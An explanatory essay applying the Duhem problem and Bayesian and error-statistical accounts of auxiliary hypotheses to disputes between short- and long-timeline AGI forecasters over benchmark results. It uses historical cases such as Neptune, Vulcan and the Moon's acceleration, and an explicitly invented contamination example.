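# How short- and long-timeline forecasters explain away AI results, and when they are right to

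## The two camps and the assumptions behind every test result

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters disagree by decades about when one will exist, and test results have not settled the matter, partly because both sides can often count the same result as support. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a small example. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that the model was right on the existing trend in capabilities, but the public still considered it a flop. Both sides could accept the same numbers, with those who expect AGI soon citing the trend and those who expect it late citing the disappointment.

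Most such numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare one model with another. Some benchmarks have a held-out test set, which the makers keep private so that no developer can train a model on its questions, deliberately or by accident. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model. Wiblin would pick it if he could look at only one number. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of a fault in any single one, but a fault that most of them share would still affect the index.

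### Two tendencies, and what would refute them

The short-timeline camp expects AGI, or fully automated AI research, within a few years. They expect it to come largely from extending present methods with more data, computation and reinforcement learning (rewarding a model's successful attempts so that it makes more of them). The long-timeline camp expects AGI to take a decade or more, or to need methods that do not yet exist.

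Neither camp has a fixed membership. Opinion swung towards short timelines in late 2024 and early 2025, as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts, then turned sceptical during 2025 and swung back in early 2026. Many people also give some weight to both views. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, thinks AGI in under ten years is likely enough to warrant strong action. Someone could agree with that and still think the long-timeline camp is more likely to be right.

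Each camp defends a core hypothesis that can be stated so that it could turn out false. The short-timeline hypothesis is that extending present methods will produce AGI or fully automated AI research by the end of 2030. The long-timeline hypothesis is that nobody will build AGI before the end of 2036, because present methods lack something essential. The exact years are arbitrary, and both hypotheses would be false if plain scaling produced AGI in 2033 or a new invention produced it in 2029.

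Sceptics differ on what the missing piece might be. Wiblin lists several candidates from late 2025, including hundredfold better reliability and continual learning, which means learning on the job as an employee does. He reports that coding agents became useful that December without, as far as he could tell, any progress on these supposed blockers. A sceptic can reconcile this with the long-timeline hypothesis by arguing that well-specified programming jobs never needed continual learning. That argument keeps the hypothesis but changes an assumption about what it predicts.

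Some forecasters commit to a date, as in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. Nobody can check such a claim for years, so both camps argue from the results they have. Neither camp's core hypothesis mentions a benchmark score, so to connect it to a test result, a forecaster needs auxiliary hypotheses, or assumptions about the test, how the model was treated in it, and how far along a system should be by this year if the core hypothesis is right. The last of these is easy to leave unstated, which also makes it easy to change afterwards.

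### What a failed prediction rules out

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), gave the classic account of this difficulty. A physicist who tests a law never uses that law alone. The prediction also rests on theories about the instruments and on much else that the physicist takes for granted. Write H for the core hypothesis, A for all the auxiliaries together and E for the predicted result. If H implied E by itself, a failure of E would refute H. What the physicist actually has is this:

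- (H ∧ A) → E: if H and A are both true, E occurs.
- ¬E: E does not occur.
- Therefore ¬H ∨ ¬A: H is false, or A is false, or both are.

A forecaster's prediction usually depends on several auxiliary assumptions as well as the core hypothesis. Suppose there are five. The six statements can be true or false in 64 combinations, and a failed prediction rules out only the one in which all six are true. The core hypothesis is still true in 31 of the remaining 63. This is the Duhem problem, and both camps face it. A short-timeline forecaster who expected a high score can blame a low one on clumsy prompting, and a long-timeline forecaster who expected a low score can blame a high one on leaked answers.

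One of Duhem's examples resembles a modern dispute over what a benchmark measures. Otto Wiener wanted to refute F. E. Neumann's claim that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Combined with the accepted optics of the day, the claim implied that Wiener's experiment would produce light and dark bands, and none appeared. But the prediction also assumed that the intensity of light, which Wiener read from a photographic plate, corresponds to the mean kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's claim by assuming that intensity corresponds to the mean potential energy instead.

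Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that even if no isolated hypothesis can be conclusively refuted, it does not follow that one can always be saved by adjusting something else. Duhem thought that scientists could also rely on good sense, as he called it, when logic did not settle the matter. His example was the theory that light consists of particles. Newton's version implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory for years by altering its auxiliary assumptions, then gave it up. Logic did not force him to, but Duhem thought it would have been unreasonable to hold out longer.

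But good sense is a weak answer, and Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, treats it as raising a further problem. Duhem himself was a brilliant logician, yet he rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

Duhem had written about groups of hypotheses in physics. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) went much further, arguing that experience tests the whole of science together, and that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one changes enough elsewhere. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses could still hold that there are brick houses there by pleading hallucination, or even by amending a law of logic. Quine also argued that no statement is safe from revision, including the laws of logic. He did not recommend pleading hallucination. He thought people prefer the change that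 disturbs their other beliefs least, and that this preference is practical.

To understand arguments over AI scores, we need only a slightly broader version of Duhem's narrower claim. Gillies thinks Duhem was right to limit the claim but chose the wrong limit. In his view, it applies to high-level theories in any science, and the group of assumptions being tested is small in practice. The astronomers who worked on Uranus were not also testing their beliefs about bees and honey. Similarly, a forecaster who explains away a benchmark result doesn't revise logic, but picks an assumption to blame from a short, familiar list.

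AI testers also have an advantage over Duhem's physicist. Duhem wrote that a physicist is like a doctor, who has to diagnose the patient as a whole, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Someone who doubts a benchmark score can often work more like the watchmaker, by running the same model on fresh questions, with a better prompt, or with ten times the computation, and seeing which change moves the score.

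### Neptune and Vulcan

The standard illustration comes from astronomy, and *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) traces how philosophers have debated it since the early twentieth century. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path, and the error in its position grew by about 2 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Here H was Newton's laws of motion and gravity, and A included the number of planets. In the 1820s Friedrich Bessel had tried changing H by suggesting that gravity might depart from Newton's inverse-square law, but experiment had ruled this out. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently changed A. They each supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it had to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune, by Gillies's figure 52 arcminutes (a little under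 one degree) from the predicted position.

Neptune matched the predictions less closely than people often claim. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) describes a planet with exactly the predicted properties, but the figures in *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin et al., 2019) show that the predictions were well off. Le Verrier put the planet at 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and Adams at 37, but the true value is about 30. Their masses, 36 and 50 Earths, were two to three times too large. They were nearly right about the strength of the planet's pull on Uranus, which depends on mass divided by the square of the distance, and about where to look that autumn. That was enough for astronomers to find it with a telescope.

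Le Verrier later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by about 43 arcseconds a century. After Neptune, it must have seemed natural to blame another missing planet, and Le Verrier proposed one inside Mercury's orbit, which he called Vulcan. The anomaly fixed only a combination of Vulcan's mass and the square of its distance from the Sun, so many different planets could have explained it, and observers did report seeing one. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* recounts that Le Verrier conceded that the object in one report was too light to cause the anomaly. He still believed in Vulcan when he died in 1877, according to *The History of Astrometry* (2012). This time, however, H was wrong. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity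 gave an advance of 42.89 arcseconds a century with no extra planet, within the error range of Simon Newcomb's measurement of 41.24 ± 2.09.

Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were hard to tell apart when he made them. He proposed each planet after an anomaly had appeared, to protect the same theory, and astronomers could look for both. They found Neptune but not Vulcan, and Le Verrier refused to accept that failure as evidence against Vulcan. Even a correct excuse doesn't show that the theory it protects is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* notes that proposing Neptune worked even though Newton's theory was false. Similarly, a forecaster may be right that a test was contaminated or a model badly prompted, and still be wrong about AGI.

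Later philosophers wanted a firmer test than good sense for telling a successful rescue of a theory, like Neptune, from a failed one, like Vulcan. Imre Lakatos asked whether the rescue leads to new predictions that come true. Bayesians use probability to divide the blame for a failed prediction between the theory and the assumptions behind the test. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) reviews the Bayesian approach.

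### Five standing auxiliaries

Only a few auxiliary assumptions are usually blamed for AI test results. They all concern the gap between performance and competence, a distinction that *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) takes from cognitive science. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets the standard on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics is competent but performs badly. Each assumption in the table amounts to a claim that a model resembles one of these students.

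| Auxiliary | How it works | Effect on the score as a measure of ability | Who usually invokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Test questions or answers were in the training data, so the model can recall what it should work out | Too high | Long-timeline camp |
| Doubtful construct validity | The test measures something other than the ability in its name | Too high if shortcuts earn marks; too low if the test adds an irrelevant hurdle | Long-timeline camp about high scores, short-timeline camp about low ones |
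| Elicitation gap | Better prompts, settings or tools would have got more out of the same model | Too low | Short-timeline camp |
| Harness effects | The software around the model, which feeds it the task and gives it memory and tools, helps or hinders it | Too high if the software does part of the thinking; too low if it loses information the model needs | Both, depending on the score |
| Costly test-time compute | The model gets far more computation while answering than ordinary users would pay for, or far less than it needs | Too high as a guide to everyday use; too low under a tight limit | Long-timeline camp about expensive successes, short-timeline camp about failures under a limit |

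Contamination is the simplest to test, at least with fresh questions. *TEL'M* (2024), a guide to testing language models, advises using custom test data because developers may have trained their models on public benchmarks. A model that does well on the public questions and much worse on equally hard held-out ones has probably memorised some of the answers.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a good example of the elicitation gap. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. The scores were accurate, but the comparison was unfair because, as Andrew Lampinen noticed, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When he gave the models a few worked examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the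 people had faced.

Harness effects overlap with this, since the harness includes tools, and lacking them can hold a model back. But if programmers write a strategy for the test into the surrounding software, a high score partly reflects their work. Opponents can then argue about whether the test measures the model alone or the model with its software, and they can't settle it from a forecast that mentioned only "AI".

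More computation can change a model's answer even when nothing else changes. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental model that refines its internal state over a variable number of steps before it answers. In one test, it had to work out what "were too big" when someone putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars. After a few steps the model favoured "jars", but after more steps it favoured "glow sticks". Anyone who had stopped it early would have recorded a failure of common sense. The complaint about cost is instead made against successes, but an expensive success is still a success. Cost matters only to claims about what people will use the system for, which may change as prices fall.

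Construct validity is the hardest of the five to check because rerunning the test can't settle it. Someone has to compare the score with the ability itself or with real work. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) uses the term "downstream validity" for one version of the question, which is whether gains on the metric carry over to better performance on the tasks people care about. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that the doubt applies to both successes and failures, since a low score can reflect the demands of the test format and a high one can come from shallow shortcuts.

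A dispute over analogies shows how long such a doubt can go unresolved. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or beat average human performance on several kinds of analogy, including puzzles with strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores dropped, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, a separate skill that the models perform badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards Webb's group, but note that people also have to count steps to solve the puzzle. They conclude that whether counting is part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it depends partly on how the system under test works.

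Some forecasters say in advance that they would trust a failed test but doubt the validity of a pass. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* argues that a system which fails ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, is not AGI, while a system that solves it may not be AGI either. This is consistent, because the commenter treats solving the puzzles as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Once a model passes, however, a sceptic who reads the test this way can no longer use the old failures as evidence against it and has to name some other ability that is still missing.

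## How Bayesian reasoning divides blame between a theory and its assumptions

After a failed prediction, logic alone doesn't determine whether to blame the core hypothesis or one of the auxiliary assumptions, which is known as the Duhem problem. Bayesian reasoning divides the blame between them by degrees. A forecaster states how probable each hypothesis seemed before the result, then uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each should seem afterwards. Nobody disputes the theorem, which follows from the basic rules of probability, but philosophers disagree about whether using it this way solves the Duhem problem or only restates it with numbers.

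The calculation needs priors and likelihoods. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the result, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A likelihood is how probable the result would be if a hypothesis were true. For example, P(E | T) is the probability of result E if theory T is true. From here on, E stands for what people actually observed, whether or not anyone predicted it.

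With one theory T and one auxiliary A there are four possibilities, since each can be true or false. The steps are:

1. Multiply the priors to get the probability of each combination. This works only if T and A are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other.
2. Multiply each of the four numbers by the likelihood of E under that combination.
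3. Divide each product by the sum of all four, so that they add up to 1.
4. Add the two combinations in which T is true to get T's posterior, and do the same for A.

### Newton, the Moon and the tides

The philosopher Jon Dorling published the standard treatment in 1979 and extended it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). His example is the Moon, which astronomers had found to be speeding up very slightly over the centuries. Laplace calculated that Newtonian mechanics accounted for the effect, and astronomers took this as a triumph for the theory. Later, John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. Once he corrected it, the theory no longer fitted the observations, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment.

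Dorling considers the episode close to a controlled experiment because the observations were the same both times. Astronomers gave the theory a lot of credit when it seemed to fit them and hardly any blame when it didn't. Dorling argues that this was rational, even though it looks like bias.

T is the relevant part of Newtonian mechanics. A is the assumption that nothing, such as friction from the tides, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers kept time by the Earth's rotation, so if the Earth was slowing down, the Moon would appear to speed up. Dorling guesses that a typical astronomer of the mid-nineteenth century would have given T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6. The rest of the calculation looks like this:

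| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of E | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The probability of the theory, T, falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability of the assumption about the Earth's rotation, A, falls from 0.6 to 0.003, so nearly all the blame goes to the assumption.

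If A is false, some poorly understood influence is disturbing the measurements. Dorling estimates a 1 in 20 chance that it would produce an effect in the right direction and within about 10% of the right size, whether or not Newton was right. If A is true and Newton was wrong, some rival theory has to explain the acceleration, and few could. Theories whose equations work the same forwards and backwards in time, as Newton's do, give no long-term acceleration. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel do give one, but Laplace had shown that in one attractive class of them the acceleration would be vastly too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling therefore estimates that an astronomer would have given only about 1/50 of their belief in rival theories to those that produced an effect of the right kind. Multiplying this by the same 1 in 20 for precision gives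 a likelihood of 0.001.

The factor of 1/20 doesn't affect the posteriors. It appears in every nonzero likelihood, so it cancels, and 1/2 would give the same result. Precision does matter for confirmation, though. If Laplace's calculation had been right, the close match could have counted about twenty times more heavily in Newton's favour.

The priors matter less than one might expect. If we swap them, so that the astronomer starts out more confident in A (0.9) than in T (0.6), T falls only to 0.56, while A still drops to 0.067. Even with T at 0.9 and A at 0.99, T ends at 0.75 and A at about 0.17. Dorling thus shows that the less probable hypothesis does not always take most of the blame. Newton's theory stayed probable mainly because its rivals could not explain the result either.

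This is easier to see with odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9. Let r be the share of belief in T's rivals that goes to theories which would produce the result with A still true. Then, as long as T and A together rule out E, and E is equally likely with or without T once A is false, Dorling's formulas come to:

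- new odds on T = old odds on T × 1 / (1 + r × old odds on A)
- new odds on A = old odds on A × r × P(T is false)

For the Moon, r is 1/50, which multiplies the odds on T by 100/103. If every rival had predicted the acceleration, r would be 1, and the same priors would leave T at 0.78 and A at 0.13. If the priors were also swapped, T would end at 0.13 and A at 0.78. So when a test directly compares a theory with its rivals, the less probable hypothesis does lose more probability.

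Dorling thinks that the social sciences are usually in this second position. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose, as nearly every rival theory led one to expect. He could not easily blame an auxiliary assumption, because he needed to be almost certain of his auxiliaries to predict a revolution. Much of the blame therefore had to fall on the theory. Arguments about AI timelines are closer to this case than to the Moon example, since each camp is the other's main rival and often expects the result that counts against the other's theory.

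### An invented benchmark result

In this invented example, two forecasters disagree only about L, the long-timeline core hypothesis. The sceptic, who doubts that AGI is near, gives L a probability of 0.8, and the believer in short timelines gives it 0.2. Both give a probability of 0.7 to A, the claim that a certain test is clean, meaning that its answers were not in a model's training data. Both also treat A as independent of L. The model then gets a high score, E, on the test.

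They also agree on how likely a high score would be:

- 0.02 if L is true and the test is clean, because the model should lack the ability.
- 0.8 if L is true and the test is contaminated.
- 0.5 if L is false and the test is clean, because AGI could be close without this particular model being good enough.
- 0.8 if L is false and the test is contaminated.

For the sceptic, the four products, in the same order, are 0.0112, 0.192, 0.07 and 0.048, which add up to 0.3212. The first two, where L is true, make up 63% of the total, so the sceptic's belief in L falls from 0.8 to 0.63. The first and third, where the test is clean, make up 25%, so the sceptic is 25% confident that the test is clean. The believer's products are 0.0028, 0.048, 0.28 and 0.192, so the believer's belief in L falls from 0.2 to 0.10, and the believer is 54% confident that the test is clean.

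The two agreed about the test before they saw the score, and now they disagree. Both have followed the same rules from the same likelihoods, so the sceptic is not being unfair to the test. They also agree on how strongly the score counts against L. A high score has a probability of 0.254 if L is true and 0.59 if L is false, so both multiply the odds on L by 0.43. Their opinions of L affect only what they conclude about the test. The sceptic would find a high score on a clean test very surprising, so contamination becomes the best explanation.

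Now suppose someone checks the test for contamination. A clean test passes with probability 0.9 and a contaminated one with probability 0.09, whether or not L is true. The table gives both forecasters' beliefs at each stage, including what they would have believed if the test had failed.

| | Sceptic: L true | Sceptic: test clean | Believer: L true | Believer: test clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
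| After the high score | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| If the test then passes the check | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| If the test fails the check | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

If the test passes the contamination check, the sceptic's belief in L falls by more than it did after the high score, even though the check isn't about AGI. This is because passing removes the explanation that let the sceptic keep believing L despite the score. If the test fails, both forecasters return almost to their original beliefs. They are right to, because a high score on a contaminated test is weak evidence about L.

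The check is useful because its result depends on the state of the test, not on anyone's view of AGI. If the test passes the check, both forecasters multiply their odds that it is clean by ten. A sceptic's unsupported claim that the answers leaked adds no such evidence, and neither does a believer's denial. Checking the test before giving it to the model would lead to the same final beliefs, but the two forecasters would start their argument already agreeing that the test was 96% likely to be clean.

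Even without a check, the sceptic might still have to doubt L if other tests kept producing high scores. Suppose there are three tests, each with the same probabilities as the first, and whether one leaked is independent of whether the others did. To blame contamination for all three high scores, the sceptic would have to assume three separate leaks. Each high score multiplies the odds on L by 0.43, so the sceptic's belief in L falls from 0.8 to 0.63, then 0.43, then 0.24.

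But suppose the tests share a single source of contamination, such as one public website that hosts all the answers, so that they are either all clean or all contaminated. After three high scores, the sceptic's belief in L is then 0.72, higher than after one. Contaminated tests produce three high scores about half the time, whereas clean tests do so only one time in eight even if L is false, so a longer run of high scores is stronger evidence of a leak. How much a series of good results should change the sceptic's mind therefore depends on whether one excuse could explain all of them.

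Dorling gives a more extreme example of a success that arouses suspicion. Suppose someone in a well-run experiment on extrasensory perception guesses a thousand cards in a row correctly. Defenders of extrasensory perception describe it as a delicate effect that almost never meets ideal conditions, so a perfect run is very improbable under their own theory. It is much more probable if someone cheated. Dorling concludes that the result would discredit the defenders' claims, even though it is exactly what their theory predicts for ideal conditions.

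### Strevens on separating blame from other evidence

Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), objects that the standard solution begs the question against people who think the Duhem problem has no solution. Part of the trouble is that the standard calculation mixes the blame a theory deserves because the result refuted the conjunction of theory and auxiliary with any other evidence the result provides about the theory. In the Moon example, Newton's theory does well largely because its rivals could not explain the acceleration. That is good evidence for the theory, but it isn't a general way to divide blame between two hypotheses that have failed together.

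Strevens therefore asks what someone should believe after learning only that L and A are not both true. The formula takes three steps. First, if L is true but the conjunction is false, A must be false, so the surviving part of L's probability is that of L with A false. Second, the probability that the conjunction is false is 1 minus the probability that L and A are both true. Third, dividing the first by the second gives:

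P(L | not both) = P(L) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(L) × P(A))

For the sceptic this is 0.8 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.56), or 0.55, compared with 0.63 in the full calculation. For the believer it is 0.07, compared with 0.10.

The gap has two sources. First, a high score is more likely on a contaminated test (0.8) than on a clean test with L false (0.5). The score therefore favours the one with L true and a contaminated test among the three combinations that survive the refutation, which raises the sceptic's figure from 0.55 to 0.62. Second, a high score has a 2% chance even if L is true and the test is clean, so the score did not quite refute that conjunction. This adds the remaining 0.01.

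The formula in this form assumes that L and A are independent. The probability that both are true is P(L) × P(A | L), which we can write as P(L) × P(A) only if they are independent. Gershman, whose version keeps P(A | L), thinks different core hypotheses can reasonably come with different expectations about the auxiliaries. A sceptic about AI might well have such expectations, since developers who need to show progress may be more tempted to train on the test if present methods are stuck. Suppose the sceptic thinks the test is 65% likely to be clean if L is true and 90% likely if L is false, which still averages to 0.7. L then falls to 0.58 instead of 0.55, because contamination was already more likely if L was true.

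Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is a much stronger assumption than it looks. We rarely learn only that a conjunction is false, because real evidence includes details that usually bear on the theory. The algebra supports their objection. Even when the result strictly refutes the conjunction, the formula gives the correct posterior only if the result is equally likely whether L is true and A false or L is false. In the invented example those likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.59. For the Moon they are 0.05 and about 0.02, and the formula would give posteriors of 0.78 for Newton's theory and 0.13 for the assumption about the Earth's rotation. Dorling's own formulas give the same figures when every rival theory predicts the result, so using Strevens's formula in this case amounts to ignoring how badly the rivals to Newton's theory predicted it.

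The gap is even wider in another of Dorling's cases, the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could find a mistake in the simple calculation or think of a disturbance that would explain the difference. Physicists still took the experiment as strong support for it, because if the idea were false, there was almost no reason to expect an effect near that size. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two. Strevens's formula can only lower a theory's probability, so it cannot describe such a case on its own.

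Strevens replied that he meant the formula to isolate the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the conjunction, and that the rest can be taken into account separately. This seems a fair answer as long as people don't use the formula alone to reach a final opinion. Gershman thinks results that affect a theory in other ways are probably rare, but the Moon and the invented test score are both examples. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a comparison of the two models, prefers Dorling's. A forecaster deciding what to believe after a benchmark result needs the full calculation, though Strevens's formula is useful for seeing how much of the change comes from the refutation.

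### Why strong beliefs make a rescue look reasonable

The psychologist Gershman uses Strevens's formula to explain why people's beliefs survive so much contrary evidence. He argues that even a perfectly rational person would be just as stubborn if they had a strong prior belief in the central hypothesis and were ready to adopt auxiliary assumptions under which the contrary evidence was expected. He accepts that people also believe what they want to believe, which is the usual explanation.

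To see the effect of the prior, suppose three people are each 70% confident in the auxiliary, but 90%, 70% and 50% confident in the central hypothesis. After the conjunction fails, Strevens's formula lowers their confidence in the hypothesis to 73%, 41% and 23%. The first person has lost about a fifth of their confidence and the last more than half, so the first looks much more stubborn. But the failure has multiplied each person's odds on the hypothesis by the same factor, 0.3. They differ much more in how far they revise the auxiliary. The first person's confidence in it falls to 19%, and the last person's falls to 54%.

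The second condition concerns how well the excuse fits. The formula assumes that whatever replaces the old auxiliary makes the result practically certain. Gershman justifies this by assuming that people expect only a few of the possible auxiliaries to be at all probable, and that they expect a true explanation to predict what happened almost without fail. After a surprise, nearly all the probability moves to the few auxiliaries that fit. On this model, these are the ones that the evidence has not eliminated, though they may look like excuses made up for the occasion.

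He cites experiments suggesting that people do think this way. In one, Schulz and Sommerville showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time. The children inferred that something hidden was blocking it rather than that it worked at random. In another, Perfors and Navarro asked people to suggest rules that might pick out a set of numbers between 1 and 1,000. 83% of the suggested rules covered no more than a fifth of the numbers.

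An excuse protects a theory much less when it explains the result poorly. Suppose only a handful of the invented test's answers could have leaked, so that a leak would produce a high score 10% of the time instead of 80%. The sceptic's belief in L would then fall to 0.32 instead of 0.63. "The test might be contaminated" is therefore too vague to defend a theory. The sceptic also needs to say how much contamination there was and whether it was enough to explain the score.

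Gershman sets aside whether these rescues are justified, because his aim is to explain how people think. In his model, "ad hoc" is just a label for a hypothesis that was improbable beforehand but fits the result well, and whether such a hypothesis is good or bad depends entirely on its prior probability and its fit. The model doesn't address where the prior came from, so a forecaster who starts out 95% confident for bad reasons can follow every rule and still end up with an unreasonable belief.

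### Mayo's objection and the case for separate tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes this her main complaint. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she calls the Moon calculation "Dorling's homework problem". The exercise is to take a case in which scientists blamed the auxiliary and find probabilities that give that answer. She thinks this can always be done and doesn't show that the scientists were right. In her words, the Duhem problem "just returns as the problem of justifying the correctness of the probabilities". If someone swaps T and A throughout, the same arithmetic leads to blaming the theory instead of the auxiliary.

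That last point is compatible with Dorling's finding that swapping the priors makes little difference, because Mayo swaps the likelihoods too, so that the anomaly is hard to explain unless T is false. She is right that the inputs determine the answer, but Dorling's result shows that the likelihoods matter most, and people can argue about those in public. For example, Laplace's work on the speed of gravity was a reason for thinking that Newton's rivals could not explain the acceleration, whatever anyone felt about Newton.

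Still, that input is the hardest to justify. To know how likely the anomaly would be if Newton were wrong, an astronomer must consider every alternative to Newton, including those nobody has thought of. Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, called the question "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future history of science. Mayo adds that Dorling leaves a probability of only 0.1 for all these alternatives together. Abner Shimony, another philosopher, advised giving fairly low priors to the theories under consideration to leave more probability for unknown ones. The astronomers also already knew about the acceleration, so they would have to imagine how strongly they would have expected it without that knowledge. AI forecasters face a similar problem, because "not L" covers every way AGI might come early, and a single likelihood of 0.5 has to average over all of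 them.

Mayo also thinks the calculation's conclusion is too strong. She distinguishes having positive grounds for thinking an auxiliary is false from lacking grounds for thinking it is true. A posterior of 0.003 for the assumption about tides suggests that astronomers had positive grounds for rejecting it, as though they had practically established that something was affecting the Earth's rotation. In her view, the anomaly by itself supported only the weaker claim that they lacked grounds for accepting it. Astronomers couldn't blame Newton's theory, because they hadn't ruled out tidal friction, but they hadn't shown that friction was responsible either.

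Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, proposes testing the auxiliary assumption separately instead. She argues that scientists don't accept an excuse for a failed prediction until someone has found separate evidence for it. In her approach, called error statistics, probability describes how reliable a test is, not how strongly anyone believes a hypothesis. A claim such as "tidal friction caused this" is supported only if it has passed a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. The tester's confidence in Newton's theory should make no difference.

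Her example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. He was known to favour Einstein's theory, which made his opponents more suspicious of the excuse and led both sides to examine each other's arguments more closely. People accepted the excuse because a detailed analysis of the data showed that the mirror was at fault, not because Eddington was confident in Einstein. Ronald Giere, another philosopher, makes the related point that scientists generally understand their instruments far better than the things they study with them.

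This fits the invented example well. After the high score, the sceptic's confidence in the test fell from 70% to 25% entirely because of opinions about AGI, without any new information about the test itself. Mayo would say the sceptic wasn't yet entitled to blame contamination. When the test passed the check, the sceptic's confidence in it rose to 77%, higher than at the start. The probabilities that made the check informative, 0.9 and 0.09, were facts about how reliable the check was, which is how Mayo thinks probability should be used.

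A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this, because the separate test goes into the calculation as another piece of evidence. Bayesians can also reply that people often have to form an opinion before anyone has run that test. A sceptic who has to plan for next year can honestly say "we can't yet say what went wrong", but that doesn't settle how much to rely on L in the meantime. Dorling addresses the worry about arbitrary priors by varying them over a reasonable range and seeing whether the conclusion survives. He estimates that astronomers' confidence in the assumption about the Earth's rotation ran from a little below a half to about 0.99, and his conclusion holds throughout. Varying the priors is less reassuring for AI, where reasonable people give L anything from 0.2 to 0.8 and end up disagreeing about whether the test was clean.

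Mayo's stronger claim, that scientists use non-Bayesian methods to settle such disputes in practice, could be true even if she is wrong about the foundations of statistics. Followers of Karl Popper can also allow for separate tests of auxiliary assumptions. In *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), Rowbottom argues that one can measure how well an auxiliary has stood up to testing, just as one can for a theory, and that Popper's approach does as well as the Bayesian one on this point. Under all three approaches, a forecaster who blames contamination should check for it.

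But a check settles the matter only if both sides accept how reliable it is. Suppose the sceptic thinks a contaminated test would pass 45% of the time instead of 9%, perhaps because the check looks for exact copies of the questions and would miss reworded ones. The same clean result then lowers the sceptic's belief in L only from 0.63 to 0.53. This criticism of the check may be sound, or it may be another excuse. The forecasters can again test it, by running the check on material known to contain reworded questions. It would also help to agree on the error rates before they see whether the test passes.

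## When rescuing a theory is legitimate

When a prediction fails, people usually offer an excuse that no one has tested yet. Philosophers of science have therefore looked for ways to judge such excuses by what they add to the theory and by what their defenders do next.

The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of science, wanted scientists to state in advance what observation would make them give up a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he condemned defending a refuted theory by adding an ad hoc assumption or reinterpreting the theory to avoid refutation. He did accept new assumptions that made the theory more testable, so that it ruled out more possible observations. Explaining a high score by saying the answers leaked meets this standard if the speaker also predicts that the model will do much worse on fresh questions.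 Saying the model didn't really understand the questions fails if the speaker can't describe what understanding would look like, because the theory then allows the high score without ruling out anything new.

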